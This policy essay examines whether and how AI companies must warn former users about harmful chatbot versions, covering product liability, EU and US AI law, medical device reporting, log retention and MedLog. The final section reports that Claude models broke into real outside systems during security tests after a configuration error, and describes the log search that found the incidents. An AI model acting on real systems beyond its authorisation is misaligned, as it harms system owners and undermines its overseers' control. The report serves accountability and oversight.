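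A company supplies a chatbot anew in every session, unlike a cultivator, which leaves the factory once. Riker Danzig's *After The Sale*, a law firm's guide to New Jersey law, quotes a statute on dangers that a maker discovers after a product "leaves its control", but a hosted model never leaves the company's control. Smith suggests that subscriptions and automatic updates can amount to a series of new sales, each judged by what the seller knew at the time.

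On that view, if the company had discovered the medicine problem in April, while the March version was still running, it would have owed a warning to everyone who opened the chatbot from then on. This would be the ordinary duty to warn when supplying a product. The company could not argue that users were hard to find, because it could show the warning on their screens. The same applies to any danger in a later version that they still use.

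Former users don't start new sessions, so they won't see a warning shown in one. The company no longer supplies them with the product, so section 10 applies much as it would to a machine already sold. The section also covers products that a company distributes without selling, so it should not matter that many former users never paid.

### Whether a chatbot is a product

All of this assumes that a chatbot is a product. US courts have traditionally treated software as a service and have refused to apply product liability to ideas or words. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court refused to hold an encyclopedia's publisher liable for a defective product after two people relied on the book to pick mushrooms, ate poisonous ones and needed liver transplants.

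A federal judge in Florida considered this distinction for a chatbot in May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued after her teenage son, a heavy user of Character.AI, killed himself. *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law* (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026) reports that the judge treated the app as a product for claims that arose from defects in the app itself rather than from the ideas expressed in it. One alleged defect was that the app did not check users' ages. The judge also allowed the failure-to-warn claim to proceed.

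That ruling only allowed the case to continue. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says it is still unsettled whether generative AI is legally a product, and notes that the parties settled before the court reached the merits. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog (2025), warns that such early victories may give plaintiffs false hope.

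Later cases have not settled the question. In the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a California Superior Court judge brought together twelve lawsuits against OpenAI, according to The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). One was filed by Allan Brooks, whose month-long delusion came up earlier. McWaters and Stubblefield take the title of the proceedings as a sign that courts are embracing the product argument. The title is weak evidence, and Mondaq reports that in one of the cases, *Raine*, the court has yet to resolve duty, defect or causation. In April 2026 a federal judge let another ChatGPT case proceed, but the ruling, reported in The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, concerned an overlapping state lawsuit.

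Google has challenged the distinction in *Garcia*. In a case about a man who killed himself after using its Gemini chatbot, it argued that complaints about design are really complaints about what the chatbot wrote (MLex's *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide* (2026)). The argument has some merit, because if the March version told people to stop their medicine, the danger was in what it wrote. But its maker also chose how to train the model and whether to block such advice, so lawyers can describe almost any harmful answer as a design defect. A missing age check is clearly a matter of design, but most of the harms discussed here are harder to classify.

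Sharkey would drop the distinction and ask whether the technology exposes society to grave and widespread risk. Her test suits the purpose of product liability, but under it a best-selling book of bad medical advice might also count as a product. A better reason to treat chatbots differently from books is that a company can measure how its model behaves across millions of conversations and then change it.

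Plaintiffs may not need to prove that a chatbot is a product. In 2023 a California judge ruled that social media platforms were not products but let claims for ordinary negligence continue, and in March 2026 a jury found Instagram and YouTube negligent. Another part of the Restatement requires reasonable care from anyone whose past conduct has created a continuing risk of physical harm. A court could use that principle to require a warning from a chatbot company even if it considered the chatbot a service. It would be harder to apply this principle to purely psychological harm.

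### When contact is worth its cost

Factor 4 weighs the risk against the burden without specifying how. A more exact version is to contact people when

p × a × H > c + f

where *p* is the chance that a recipient is affected and can still benefit, *a* is the chance that such a person acts on the message, and *H* is the harm they then avoid. On the other side, *c* is the cost per contact and *f* is the expected harm per recipient from needless alarm.

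Suppose, with invented figures, that 40% of the two million account holders open the email and a quarter of those act on it, so *a* is 10%. Acting prevents harm worth $50,000. Each contact costs $0.50, including a helpline. Opening the email causes worry valued at $5 on average, so *f* is $2 per recipient. The right-hand side is then $2.50 and the left-hand side is *p* × $5,000, so the two sides are equal when *p* is 1 in 2,000.

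| Affected and can still benefit (*p*) | People in that position | People who act | Harm avoided per recipient | Write to everyone? |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 1 in 200 | 10,000 | 1,000 | $25.00 | Yes |
| 1 in 2,000 | 1,000 | 100 | $2.50 | Break-even |
| 1 in 20,000 | 100 | 10 | $0.25 | No |

Delay alone can change whether a company should warn users. If 1 in 200 users stopped a medicine and half of them could still benefit after a month, *p* would be 1 in 400 and the company should write to users. If only 1 in 20 of them could still benefit after three years, *p* would be 1 in 4,000 and it should not. A company could then escape the duty by being slow. To prevent this, a court should apply the rule as of the date the company should have known about the danger.

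Better targeting can also change the answer. In the last row of the table, suppose that all 100 people are among the 2% of users (40,000 people) who asked about their medicines. Writing only to those users raises *p* to 1 in 400 and the benefit to $12.50 per recipient. If searching the conversation logs costs $100,000, *c* rises to $3. Contact is then worthwhile unless *f* exceeds $9.50, which it might because the message would reveal that the company had searched people's conversations about their health.

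The company partly controls *a*, the share of recipients who act. If spending another dollar per recipient on a free appointment scheme tripled that share, the break-even point would fall to about 1 in 4,300. The company should therefore not be able to cite a weak response to a dull email as evidence that warning people is pointless. It would also be tempted to exaggerate *f*, so it should have to produce evidence of distress, which studies of past notifications mostly failed to find.

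The rule leaves out a person's interest in knowing what happened to them, which was part of the reason to write to the woman with the delusion. So when the rule does not require contact, that shows only that preventing the harm does not justify contact by itself.

### Small companies and large ones

In *Warning*, Lens (2014) objects to any duty to warn that depends on cost. A small manufacturer always pays less in total to warn its customers than a large one, so a court that weighs cost against danger will tend to hold the small company liable and excuse the large one. She argues that this defeats the purpose of product liability and that states should not adopt such a duty.

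The total benefit of a warning also grows with the number of users. For *N* users, the comparison is between *N* × *p* × *a* × *H* and *N* × (*c* + *f*). *N* cancels out, so the number of users doesn't affect the comparison if the other terms stay the same.

Fixed costs, such as legal fees and the investigation, make the duty stronger for large companies. If these come to $100,000, they add $0.05 per account for a company with two million accounts and $50 for one with 2,000. In the first row of the table, where each message is worth $25, the large company should write and the small one need not, which is the reverse of what Lens predicts.

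Her objection does apply to courts that compare the danger to one user with the cost of warning everybody. Wilson Elser's guide comes close to making that comparison when it suggests that the expense of warning about a mass-produced product may outweigh the danger. Pennsylvania's rule, which limits the duty to warn to products with small markets, has the same effect. Lens would also be right if each additional user were harder to trace, as can happen with goods that pass through shops and second-hand sales. But emailing the two-millionth account costs about the same as emailing the first, so an AI company should not be able to use its size as a defence.

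### The European approach

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It governs compensation and does not itself require warnings, but it settles several questions that are uncertain in American law.

Software counts as a product under the directive, including AI systems people use over the internet. The directive does not apply to free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. Compensation covers medically recognised psychological harm, which would include psychosis but probably not ordinary loneliness.

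The directive still excludes pure information. In 2021, under the older law, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of a reader who hurt her foot by following a newspaper column's advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours. The column should have said minutes, but the court held that the newspaper was not a defective product. A chatbot generates its advice itself, so a claimant can argue that the software malfunctioned, though it is not yet clear how courts will rule.

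A manufacturer that can still update its software remains in control of it, so the date of sale matters much less. Courts can judge the product by the safety that people were entitled to expect up to the moment control ends. The manufacturer cannot escape liability by showing that a later update introduced the fault, or that its only failure was not supplying a necessary safety update.

Someone who presents a plausible claim can also ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. But the order covers only evidence the company has, so this rule does not stop it from deleting exposure records on a schedule before anyone complains.

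An injured person normally has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was responsible. The directive also sets a final limit of ten years from the product's release, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. A delay in discovering the cause does not extend the limit. If the March version caused an illness within two weeks but nobody made the connection for eleven years, the claim would be too late. A harm that first appeared after eleven years could still qualify.

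These limits give companies a reason to send direct notice. Recipients of a clear letter about the March version would learn of the defect and its maker, so anyone who already knew of their injury would then have three years to sue. A company that stayed silent could face claims for much longer.

German courts have gone further than the directive by requiring makers to look for danger. Under general negligence law, a manufacturer must monitor its product after sale, a duty called the *Produktbeobachtungspflicht*. It must collect and assess complaints and actively follow accident reports, scientific literature and experience with similar products. If it finds a serious danger, it must respond, usually with a warning. An AI company in Germany therefore could not defend itself by saying it chose not to investigate.

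The duty can extend to what other companies add to a product. In 1986 Germany's Federal Court of Justice considered the death of a motorcyclist whose Honda had become unstable with another firm's fairing. It held that a motorcycle maker may have to watch for dangers from accessories it did not make. By analogy, a model developer might have to watch for dangers that arise when app companies add their own instructions and memory features.

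In Germany, as in the United States, a duty to warn does not automatically include a duty to repair. In 2008 the same court refused to make a manufacturer pay for refitting electric care beds, because the insurer that had supplied them already knew about the danger. German judges also have not created a general duty to keep a list of users, so a chatbot company that discovered a danger by observing its product might still have to warn people through the press.

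## What AI laws require to be kept, reported and told

To know whether product liability law requires a warning, a company has to guess what a court would later consider reasonable. AI laws can be more definite, because legislators can state in advance what a company must record, how fast it must report a harm and whom it must tell. The table covers the main rules in Europe and the United States, and one from China. In the EU's AI Act, a *provider* is whoever puts a system on the market under its own name, usually the developer. An app company that sells a product built on someone else's model also counts.

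| Rule | Whom it binds | What they must keep or report | For how long, or how soon | Who learns of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, logs | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Automatic event logs | At least six months | Authorities that ask |
| EU AI Act, documentation | Providers of high-risk systems | Technical file, including a monitoring plan | Ten years from launch | Authorities that ask |
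| EU AI Act, incidents | Providers of high-risk systems | Deaths, serious harm to health and other serious incidents | Within 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for the most widespread | National authorities or the EU's AI Office |
| EU AI Act, corrections | Providers of high-risk systems | Correction, withdrawal or recall | Immediately | Distributors, deployers and importers, plus authorities if there is a risk |
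| EU code of practice | Signatories with the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents | Report within 2 to 15 days, keep records for five years | AI Office, sometimes national authorities |
| California's frontier AI law | Developers of the largest models | Critical safety incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | State authorities |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of such models | Safety incidents | Within 72 hours | State authorities |
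| California's companion chatbot law | Companies that run companion chatbots | Number of referrals to crisis services | Yearly from July 2027 | State suicide prevention office |
| Colorado's 2024 AI law, original text | Developers and deployers of high-risk systems | Discrimination they discover; deployers' impact assessments | Report within 90 days, keep assessments for three years | Attorney general; developers also tell deployers |
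| China's labelling rules | Services that supply AI content without a visible label | Who received it | At least six months | Authorities that ask |
| US medical device rules | Manufacturers, importers and hospitals | Deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions | Usually within 30 days for manufacturers | Mainly the FDA |

None of these rules requires a company to tell the people who used a system that it may have harmed them. The information they require goes mainly to public authorities. Under the AI Act's rule on corrections and Colorado's law, it also goes to the businesses that deploy the system.

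### High-risk systems in Europe

Most of the AI Act's record-keeping duties apply only to *high-risk* systems. These include systems that screen job applicants, score people's credit or assess benefit claims, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime. Providers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* puts the minimum at six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers.

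A regulator could reasonably argue that six months is too short for a system whose harms are slow to appear. But the company first decides how long to keep the logs, and data protection law may require it to delete them sooner. The Act also sets few requirements for what a log must contain, except for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. A log could help engineers trace a fault without showing which people the system had assessed, so it may not serve as an exposure record.

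The ten-year file describes the system and how the provider controls its quality. Under *Article 18*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, each EU country must decide how the file will stay available if the provider goes bankrupt or closes. The Act has no such rule for a list of the people exposed to the system. The ten years run from the day the system reaches the market, so if a company sells it for four years, the file only has to be kept for six years after the final sale.

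Providers must collect and analyse data on how a system performs throughout its life, following a written monitoring plan. Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, the deadlines for reporting a serious incident start when the provider becomes aware of it. The rule sets no deadline for discovering an incident, so a provider that learns of an injury three years late can still report it on time.

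If a provider withdraws its recruitment software after finding that it has been rejecting older applicants unfairly, the European Commission's *Article 20* requires the provider to inform the employers that use it. An employer may well know which applicants it screened, but the article doesn't require it to contact them. The applicants should already know that the employer used a high-risk system on them, because Article 26 requires deployers to tell them. That notice might help an applicant who later reads about the fault in a newspaper if it named the software, but Article 26 doesn't require this.

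These duties will also arrive later than the EU first planned. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a law firm's summary, reports that amendments to the Act took effect on 27 July 2026. Their official text, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postpones the rules on logs, documentation and corrections as follows:

- 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring
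- 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products

Incident reporting is in a different chapter, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives its start date as 2 August 2026. The requirement probably binds few companies yet, if any, because the rules that define a high-risk system don't apply until December 2027.

Systems already in use before the new dates are exempt unless someone significantly changes their design. An employer could therefore go on using an unchanged 2026 recruitment system without having to keep its logs. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed, which would matter for software like the Dutch model that selected benefit claims for checks.

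### General-purpose models

The chatbot version released in March would probably fall outside all of those duties, because ordinary conversation is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The model behind it might come under separate rules for general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, roughly the most capable ones. A voluntary code of practice sets out how providers of these models can comply, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that they may use other methods. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026.

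The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets four deadlines for a first report, listed in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The code covers mental as well as physical harm, so a signatory would have to report cases of psychosis once it thought it reasonably likely that its model had caused them. Ordinary loneliness would probably not be serious enough to report.

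Signatories must also look for incidents. Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) describes a duty to follow media reports, research papers and incident databases, and to give users and third parties a clear way to report problems. This goes further than the American commentary on product liability, which treats constant monitoring as too burdensome. But the reports go only from users to the company and then to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

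The code defines post-market monitoring as lasting from a model's release until the company retires it, which is a poor fit for harms that emerge late. The March version was in use for three months, so monitoring of it could have ended about three years before researchers found the harm. The company would have to keep monitoring only if it counted the later versions as the same model. It would still have to report an incident it learned of after retiring the model, but it would have less reason to look for one.

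Signatories must keep their incident records for at least five years, and a description of the model's architecture and tests for ten years. Neither rule requires them to keep a working copy of the model, which researchers would need to test it years later, as the British team did with the old growth hormone.

The part of the code that best supports contacting affected people is its definition of a *resolved* incident, which requires the company to have taken measures to "rectify the harm, if possible". The AI Office could argue that a company has not rectified a harm while the people affected don't know about it. This would be a bold reading, but it would matter because signatories must send updates every four weeks until the incident is resolved.

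### When a European authority could order a warning

The 2026 amendments have the AI Office supervise most systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model, as with ChatGPT. National authorities normally supervise apps built on another company's model. The amendments also give the AI Office the powers of an ordinary product safety authority, which under the EU's market surveillance regulation include ordering a business to alert "end users at risk". The Office may also order a company to keep data the Office needs to check compliance with the Act.

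Together, these powers could provide almost everything needed for a late warning. After the first report of harm, the AI Office could order the company to keep its records of who had used the March version, and once researchers confirmed the harm, it could order the company to message those users. But the power to preserve data exists to check compliance, so the company could object if the real purpose was to contact users later. The order would also come too late if the company had already deleted the data. The AI Office's power to find a company in breach and fine it expires five years after the breach ends, so a fault in the March version that took six years to discover might go unpunished.

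Another EU law, the General Product Safety Regulation, comes closer to an automatic duty. Since December 2024 it has required businesses to notify affected consumers directly when they recall a product or need to issue a safety warning, using any customer contact details they hold. It is unsettled whether an online chatbot counts as a product under the regulation, which refers to an "item". Even if it does, the duty covers only consumers the business "can identify", so a company that deletes its customer list has to warn fewer people, as in American product liability.

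### American state laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, is about sudden catastrophes. Developers must report, for example, a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, or harm from a *catastrophic risk*. The law defines this as a danger, such as help with biological weapons, that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars of damage in a single incident. Two hundred users who stopped their medicine on the March version's advice would not qualify, even if they all died. The state keeps the reports out of public records and publishes only anonymised summaries, so even users of a model involved in an incident may never hear of it.

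New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and follows the same approach with a shorter deadline. California's companion chatbot law is more closely related to these harms. Operators must make clear that the chatbot is not human if users might think otherwise, refer suicidal users to crisis services, and every three hours remind users they know to be minors to take a break. From July 2027 they must also tell the state how often they made those referrals, without identifying users. A rising count might suggest a problem, but the state could not use it to find out what later happened to anyone.

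Colorado's 2024 law came closest to requiring a warning to individuals, but only at the time of a decision. A deployer that used AI in rejecting someone for a job or loan had to explain why and offer a chance to correct wrong data and appeal. If the developer later discovered that its system discriminated, it had 90 days to tell the attorney general and the deployers it knew of, but no one had to contact the people already rejected. Legislators postponed the law in 2025 and kept debating changes, so the original text is better evidence of what they were willing to require than of what companies must do now.

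Proposals in Congress have also tended to focus on notices during use. The GUARD Act, as introduced in October 2025, would make chatbots regularly tell users that they are not human. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, likewise requires companies to tell users in advance that a service relies on generative AI. These notices can prevent some misunderstandings, but users won't learn from them that a particular version gives dangerous advice about medicines.

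China's labelling rules are unusual in requiring a record of who received certain content. AI services must normally put a visible label on content that could mislead people. If a user asks for a version without the label, the service must keep a record of that user for at least six months. The record is meant for tracing people who misuse the content, but the rule shows that a government can require companies to record who received particular content without making them store every conversation.

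### Medical AI

Medical devices come under older and stricter rules, so they are a good test of whether reporting duties work. The FDA had authorised more than 1,350 AI-enabled devices by January 2026, according to *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* (Price, 2026). Manufacturers and importers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries, but doctors and patients have no legal duty to report anything. A manufacturer that corrects or removes a device to reduce a health risk usually has ten working days to tell the FDA.

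Price cites a study of the reports the FDA received about AI devices from 2010 to 2023. Five devices accounted for 98% of the reports, although the FDA had authorised roughly 700 by then. Some of the others may have been harmless or little used, but it is much more likely that people were not reporting problems with them.

The reports that did arrive were often of little use. Most described the fault only as a "malfunction", and many lacked basic facts such as the date of the event. Without a date, nobody can work out which version of the software was running or how long the harm took to appear. Almost a third of reports on medical devices of all kinds are late, most of them by more than six months. That is slow for software, since 43% of AI device recalls happen within a year of clearance.

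Price's more basic objection is that any reporting system collects only failures that somebody has recognised. Software that performs slightly worse for one group of patients may never prompt a report. A device can also get worse without any change to its code. When the pandemic began in 2020, hospital populations changed, and systems that predicted sepsis became much less accurate. Neither a patient harmed by such a decline nor most doctors would have any reason to suspect the software.

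Hospitals could find these problems by checking performance continuously, but Price points out that insurers rarely pay for the equipment and staff, and that a hospital gains little from sharing what it finds. The lack of funding therefore partly explains the lack of reports. A new legal duty for AI companies could fail for the same reason if nobody is paid to look for problems.

Unlike the AI laws, American medical device law provides ways to reach patients. For some implants, including pacemakers, the FDA orders manufacturers to track each device to the person who has it. The manufacturer must be able to supply that person's name and address within ten working days if asked, although patients can refuse to be on the list. The FDA can also order a company to notify people at risk. In June 2021 Philips voluntarily recalled millions of breathing machines because foam inside them could break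 down and be inhaled. Nine months later many patients still did not know about the recall, even though suppliers had delivered the machines to them, and the FDA ordered Philips to notify them.

Most chatbots are outside this system because their makers don't market them as medical devices, even though people ask them medical questions. In Europe, makers of AI medical devices report injuries under device law, and the AI Act adds only a duty to report breaches of fundamental rights, such as discrimination.

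### Retention periods and slow harms

Whether six months, five years or ten years is long enough depends on the harm, and nobody yet knows how long most AI harms take to appear. Six months would cover someone who becomes delusional over a few weeks, if the family complains promptly, but not a user who reports low well-being a year after first taking part in a study, as users in the Character.AI survey did.

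Drugs give a rough idea of how long it can take to discover harm, even with doctors involved. The median gap between the first report of a problem and a drug's withdrawal was six years, or three for drugs launched after 1960. This suggests that five-year incident records would often be long enough but sometimes too short. For about half of the withdrawn slimming drugs, a ten-year file would have expired before anyone reported a problem.

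The periods also apply to different kinds of records. The ten-year documents describe the product, and the five-year ones describe incidents that somebody has already noticed. The logs are the most likely to show who was exposed, but a company may delete them after six months. This makes the periods poorly suited to a duty to contact users. If the March version's technical file survived but its usage logs did not, investigators could establish what had gone wrong but not whom to tell.

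### Why legislators stopped there

The Commission's stated aims explain much of the design of incident reporting. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) presents reporting as a way to detect risks early and hold companies accountable. In the draft guidance, the European Commission (2025) adds that authorities can then take corrective measures in time, and that openness will build public trust. An authority can do all of this without knowing who the users are, because withdrawing a dangerous system protects everyone who would have used it next, but withdrawal does not help people who have already used it.

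Cost is another reason. According to the amendments, compliance was a heavier burden than legislators had expected because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amendments also drop a plan to impose a single binding template for monitoring plans, so that companies can design a system that fits their organisation. The Commission must still publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. Industry had asked for more. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, called for a two-year pause and complained of unclear and overlapping rules. They were complaining about the Act as a whole, not about contacting users in particular.

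There are also good practical reasons to tell the authority first. A company that has 15 days to report an incident will often not know whether its product was the cause. If it had to write to two million people then, many would worry about a danger that turned out not to exist, and some might stop reading such messages. An authority can compare reports from several companies and wait for better evidence. Privacy is another reason, since a company that never has to contact its users can hold less information about them.

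These are reasons to delay a message until someone has confirmed the harm, but they don't explain why the law should set no rules for what happens after that. A better rule would require the authority, after confirming a serious harm, to decide within a fixed time whether the company must contact the people exposed, and to publish its reasons if it decided against contact. In the great majority of cases, companies would pay only for keeping a record of who used which version.

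## Which records to keep, who holds them and what they cost

An authority that orders a company to contact the users of a harmful version depends on records the company made years earlier. Five kinds of record matter, and they differ greatly in size and in how much they reveal about people.

| Record | What it contains | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Version history | The weights, system prompt, memory features and tools in force on each date | What exactly was running? |
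| Exposure record | Which account used which version, and when | Who used it? |
| Conversation log | The stored text, images, audio or agent actions | What did it tell them or do for them? |
| Safety flags | Labels and scores that filters or reviewers attached to a conversation | Did anyone notice a problem at the time? |
| Contact details | An email address, phone number or postal address | Where can the company write to them? |

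A version history has to cover the *system prompt* as well as the weights. The system prompt is the set of standing instructions a company gives the model before the user types anything, and rewriting it can quickly change a chatbot's behaviour. If the company recorded only the model's name, investigators might later test the right weights with the wrong instructions and miss the problem. Memory is harder to record, because the notes a chatbot stores about one person change only its answers to that person. The version history can show that the memory feature was on, but the notes are as private as a conversation log.

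Without those notes, a version history contains no personal data, so a company could keep it indefinitely without exposing any user.

### Everyone, or only the people who got bad advice

To write to everyone who used the March version, the company needs its version history, its exposure records and a list of addresses, but not the content of users' conversations.

Exposure records can't identify the people who got advice from the March version to stop a medicine. Suppose that 40,000 of the two million account holders asked about their medicines and 4,000 of them got a dangerous answer. The exposure records look the same for those 4,000 people as for someone who wanted a pasta recipe. To find them, the company needs the conversation logs or something it derived from those logs.

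Keeping only the conversations that safety filters flag can miss harmed users, because most flags were designed to catch users who break the rules. Under its *Data retention policy*, for example, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, keeps extra data when its filters flag a prompt as violating its usage policy. Someone who asks whether she can stop her blood pressure tablets has not violated that policy. Filters also detect only problems that somebody has already thought of. If nobody suspected the March version's medical advice in March, its conversations were not flagged for it, and a new filter can search only the logs that still exist.

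### MedLog

The most detailed proposal for recording AI use comes from medicine. Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025), in *A global log for medical AI*, describe MedLog, a standard format modelled on the event logs that computer networks have long kept. Each time a model runs, the system creates a record with nine fields:

1. **Header:** the time, the server and a number that identifies the event
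2. **Model:** the exact model and version
3. **User:** the person or program that ran it
4. **Target:** the person or thing the output is about, such as a patient
5. **Inputs:** the data or prompt the model received
6. **Internal artifacts:** intermediate steps, such as written reasoning (optional)
7. **Outputs:** what patients or staff saw
8. **Outcomes:** what happened afterwards, where anyone knows
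9. **Feedback:** ratings or comments from users

The first four fields form an exposure record. Recording the user separately from the target is useful well beyond hospitals, because the person who runs an AI system is often not the one it affects. A recruiter's software, for example, could record the job applicant as the target. MedLog also lets a hospital add an outcome to an existing record when it learns of one. MedLog has no address field, since a hospital can look up the address from the patient's number.

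Noori and colleagues have tried MedLog at four sites, the smallest with 15 tetanus patients in Ho Chi Minh City and the largest with 791,319 patients in New York, where a model predicted who would miss an appointment. At one site, an intensive care unit in Bern, a model warned staff of circulatory failure. Its risk score fell from 0.18 to 0.01 as patients' last blood tests went out of date, even for patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours. The model had partly learned to treat a recent test as a sign that doctors were worried. Staff could easily have taken the falling score to mean that a patient was improving.

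Tests before release had found only a minor effect because they left out the periods when measurements were missing. Researchers needed inputs, outputs and outcomes together to discover the fault. Exposure records alone would not have been enough, so a company that keeps only those will depend on someone else to discover what went wrong.

MedLog lets hospitals limit what they record and how long they keep it. They could record every step during a pilot and after a major update, then switch to a random sample or to cases that look risky. They could also keep summaries for a long time and detailed records for a short one. Noori and colleagues acknowledge that recording only risky-looking cases could miss failures that develop slowly, which is a serious drawback for detecting harms that appear late.

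Random sampling avoids that bias, but it doesn't let the company warn most of the people affected. If the company had kept a random 1% of the March conversations, it would have about 400 of the 40,000 exchanges about medicines, assuming one exchange per person. That is enough to estimate that the version gave dangerous answers in about 10% of those exchanges. But the company could identify only about 40 of the 4,000 people who received a dangerous answer.

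MedLog also does not capture chatbots that patients use on their own phones, and outcomes may appear years later in another institution's files. A consumer chatbot company could still copy part of the design. For hospitals with little infrastructure, Noori and colleagues suggest recording at least the header, the model and the outputs. A company that wanted to be able to contact people would instead need at least the header, the model and the user.

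### What companies keep now

OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* explain how long each company keeps individual users' data. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* covers businesses, including those that build products on Claude through its API, the interface that lets one program use another.

| Data | How long the company keeps it |
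|---|---|
| ChatGPT, saved chats | Until the user deletes them |
| ChatGPT, deleted chats | Up to 30 days, with exceptions for security, legal duties and chats already separated from the account |
| ChatGPT, temporary chats | Up to 30 days |
| Claude, chats of users who refuse to let Anthropic train on them | Up to 30 days in back-end storage |
| Claude, chats of users who allow training | Five years |
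| Claude, deleted chats | Up to 30 days |
| Claude, flagged chats | Up to two years, and safety scores up to seven |
| Claude through the API | Up to 30 days, with exceptions, or not at all under a zero-retention agreement |

OpenAI holds far more than it would need to contact people who keep their accounts and never delete anything. It may hold very little about people who delete their accounts, because their chats then go on the same 30-day deletion schedule. Thirty days is short even for harms that appear quickly. The man who replaced his table salt with sodium bromide took it for three months, so if he had deleted the chat on the first day, it could have been gone long before he reached hospital.

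Anthropic keeps flagged material longest. It could still have a safety score seven years after someone asked for help with a phishing email, but might delete a conversation about blood pressure tablets within a month.

These periods mainly apply to the content of conversations. A duty to contact users depends more on how long the company keeps a record of which version each account used, and it could keep that record after deleting the conversation. For example, it could keep the date and version label of a signed-in user's temporary chat without keeping the text.

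Business customers can sometimes arrange for Anthropic to store nothing, but Anthropic has limited that option for its most powerful models. Its *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* requires prompts and outputs to be kept for 30 days, for safety purposes, on every platform that offers those models. So a developer can impose a minimum retention period on its customers when it considers the risk serious enough. If it asked them to keep a version label and a date for several years, those records would reveal much less than a month of full text.

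Google and Meta have much vaguer general clauses. According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks company policies, Google reserves the right to keep some data longer for purposes such as security and preventing fraud, and Meta's WhatsApp stores information until it no longer needs it, or until the account is deleted or inactive. Neither clause gives a number of days or deals specifically with a chatbot, so they don't establish how long Gemini or Meta AI keeps a conversation.

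People can also use some chatbots, including ChatGPT, without an account. The company may then see an IP address or a browser cookie, but it has no email address to write to. A notice on the chatbot's home page might reach users who return.

### Who could carry which duty

When the developer and the deployer are separate companies, each may have only half of the information needed to warn users. With *open-weight models*, whose weights anyone can download, it's possible that nobody has either half.

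| Arrangement | Who knows what was running | Who knows the people affected | Duty each could realistically carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer runs its own chatbot | The developer | The developer, if they signed in | The developer keeps both records and writes to users |
| A company builds an app on a developer's model | The developer knows the model, and the app company knows its own instructions and tools | The app company | The developer labels each version and warns app companies, which store the labels and write to users |
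| An employer or agency uses AI to assess people | The supplier | The employer or agency | The supplier warns the employer, which contacts the people it assessed |
| A company runs an open-weight model on its own servers | The company | The company | The company records which file it ran, watches for the developer's notices and writes to users |
| Someone runs an open-weight model at home | Only that person | Only that person | The developer posts a public notice where people download the model |

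The second arrangement resembles the chain from blood bank to hospital to patient, except that a unit of blood keeps its number, while an app that requests a model by a general name such as "latest" may get a different version the next day. The developer should therefore send an exact version label with every answer, and the app company should store that label, not the name it requested. Zero-retention agreements don't prevent this, because the app company keeps the label in its own records.

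App companies also need to pass warnings to the model's developer. An app company may be the first to receive complaints about a model that hundreds of other apps use. If it tells the developer, the developer can warn the others. Without a duty to pass complaints on, each app company might see two or three cases and dismiss them.

If the app company's system prompt caused the problem, the developer's version history won't show it. The app company should therefore keep a dated copy of the prompt, which takes up almost no space.

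Researchers can test the exact version of an open-weight model years later, even if its developer has closed, because a downloaded file stays the same unless someone edits it. A short digital fingerprint can confirm that two copies are identical. But many people modify these models before using them, and a modified copy may lack the original's faults or have new ones.

Requiring developers of open-weight models to identify everyone who runs a copy would be unreasonable. They would have to control how people use the files, which would defeat much of the purpose of releasing them. A more realistic duty is to publish a list of known dangers. Software for running models at home could check that list and warn users without sending their names to the developer.

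### Anthropic's search of its own logs

Anthropic's disclosures in 2026 show what a company can find by going back through its logs, and how long that can take. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

Anthropic found these incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The scan missed some transcripts that also involved internet access, and these contained a fourth incident, from January. Staff noticed the missed transcripts only in August, while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluator. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged. The wider search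 found no other case as serious.

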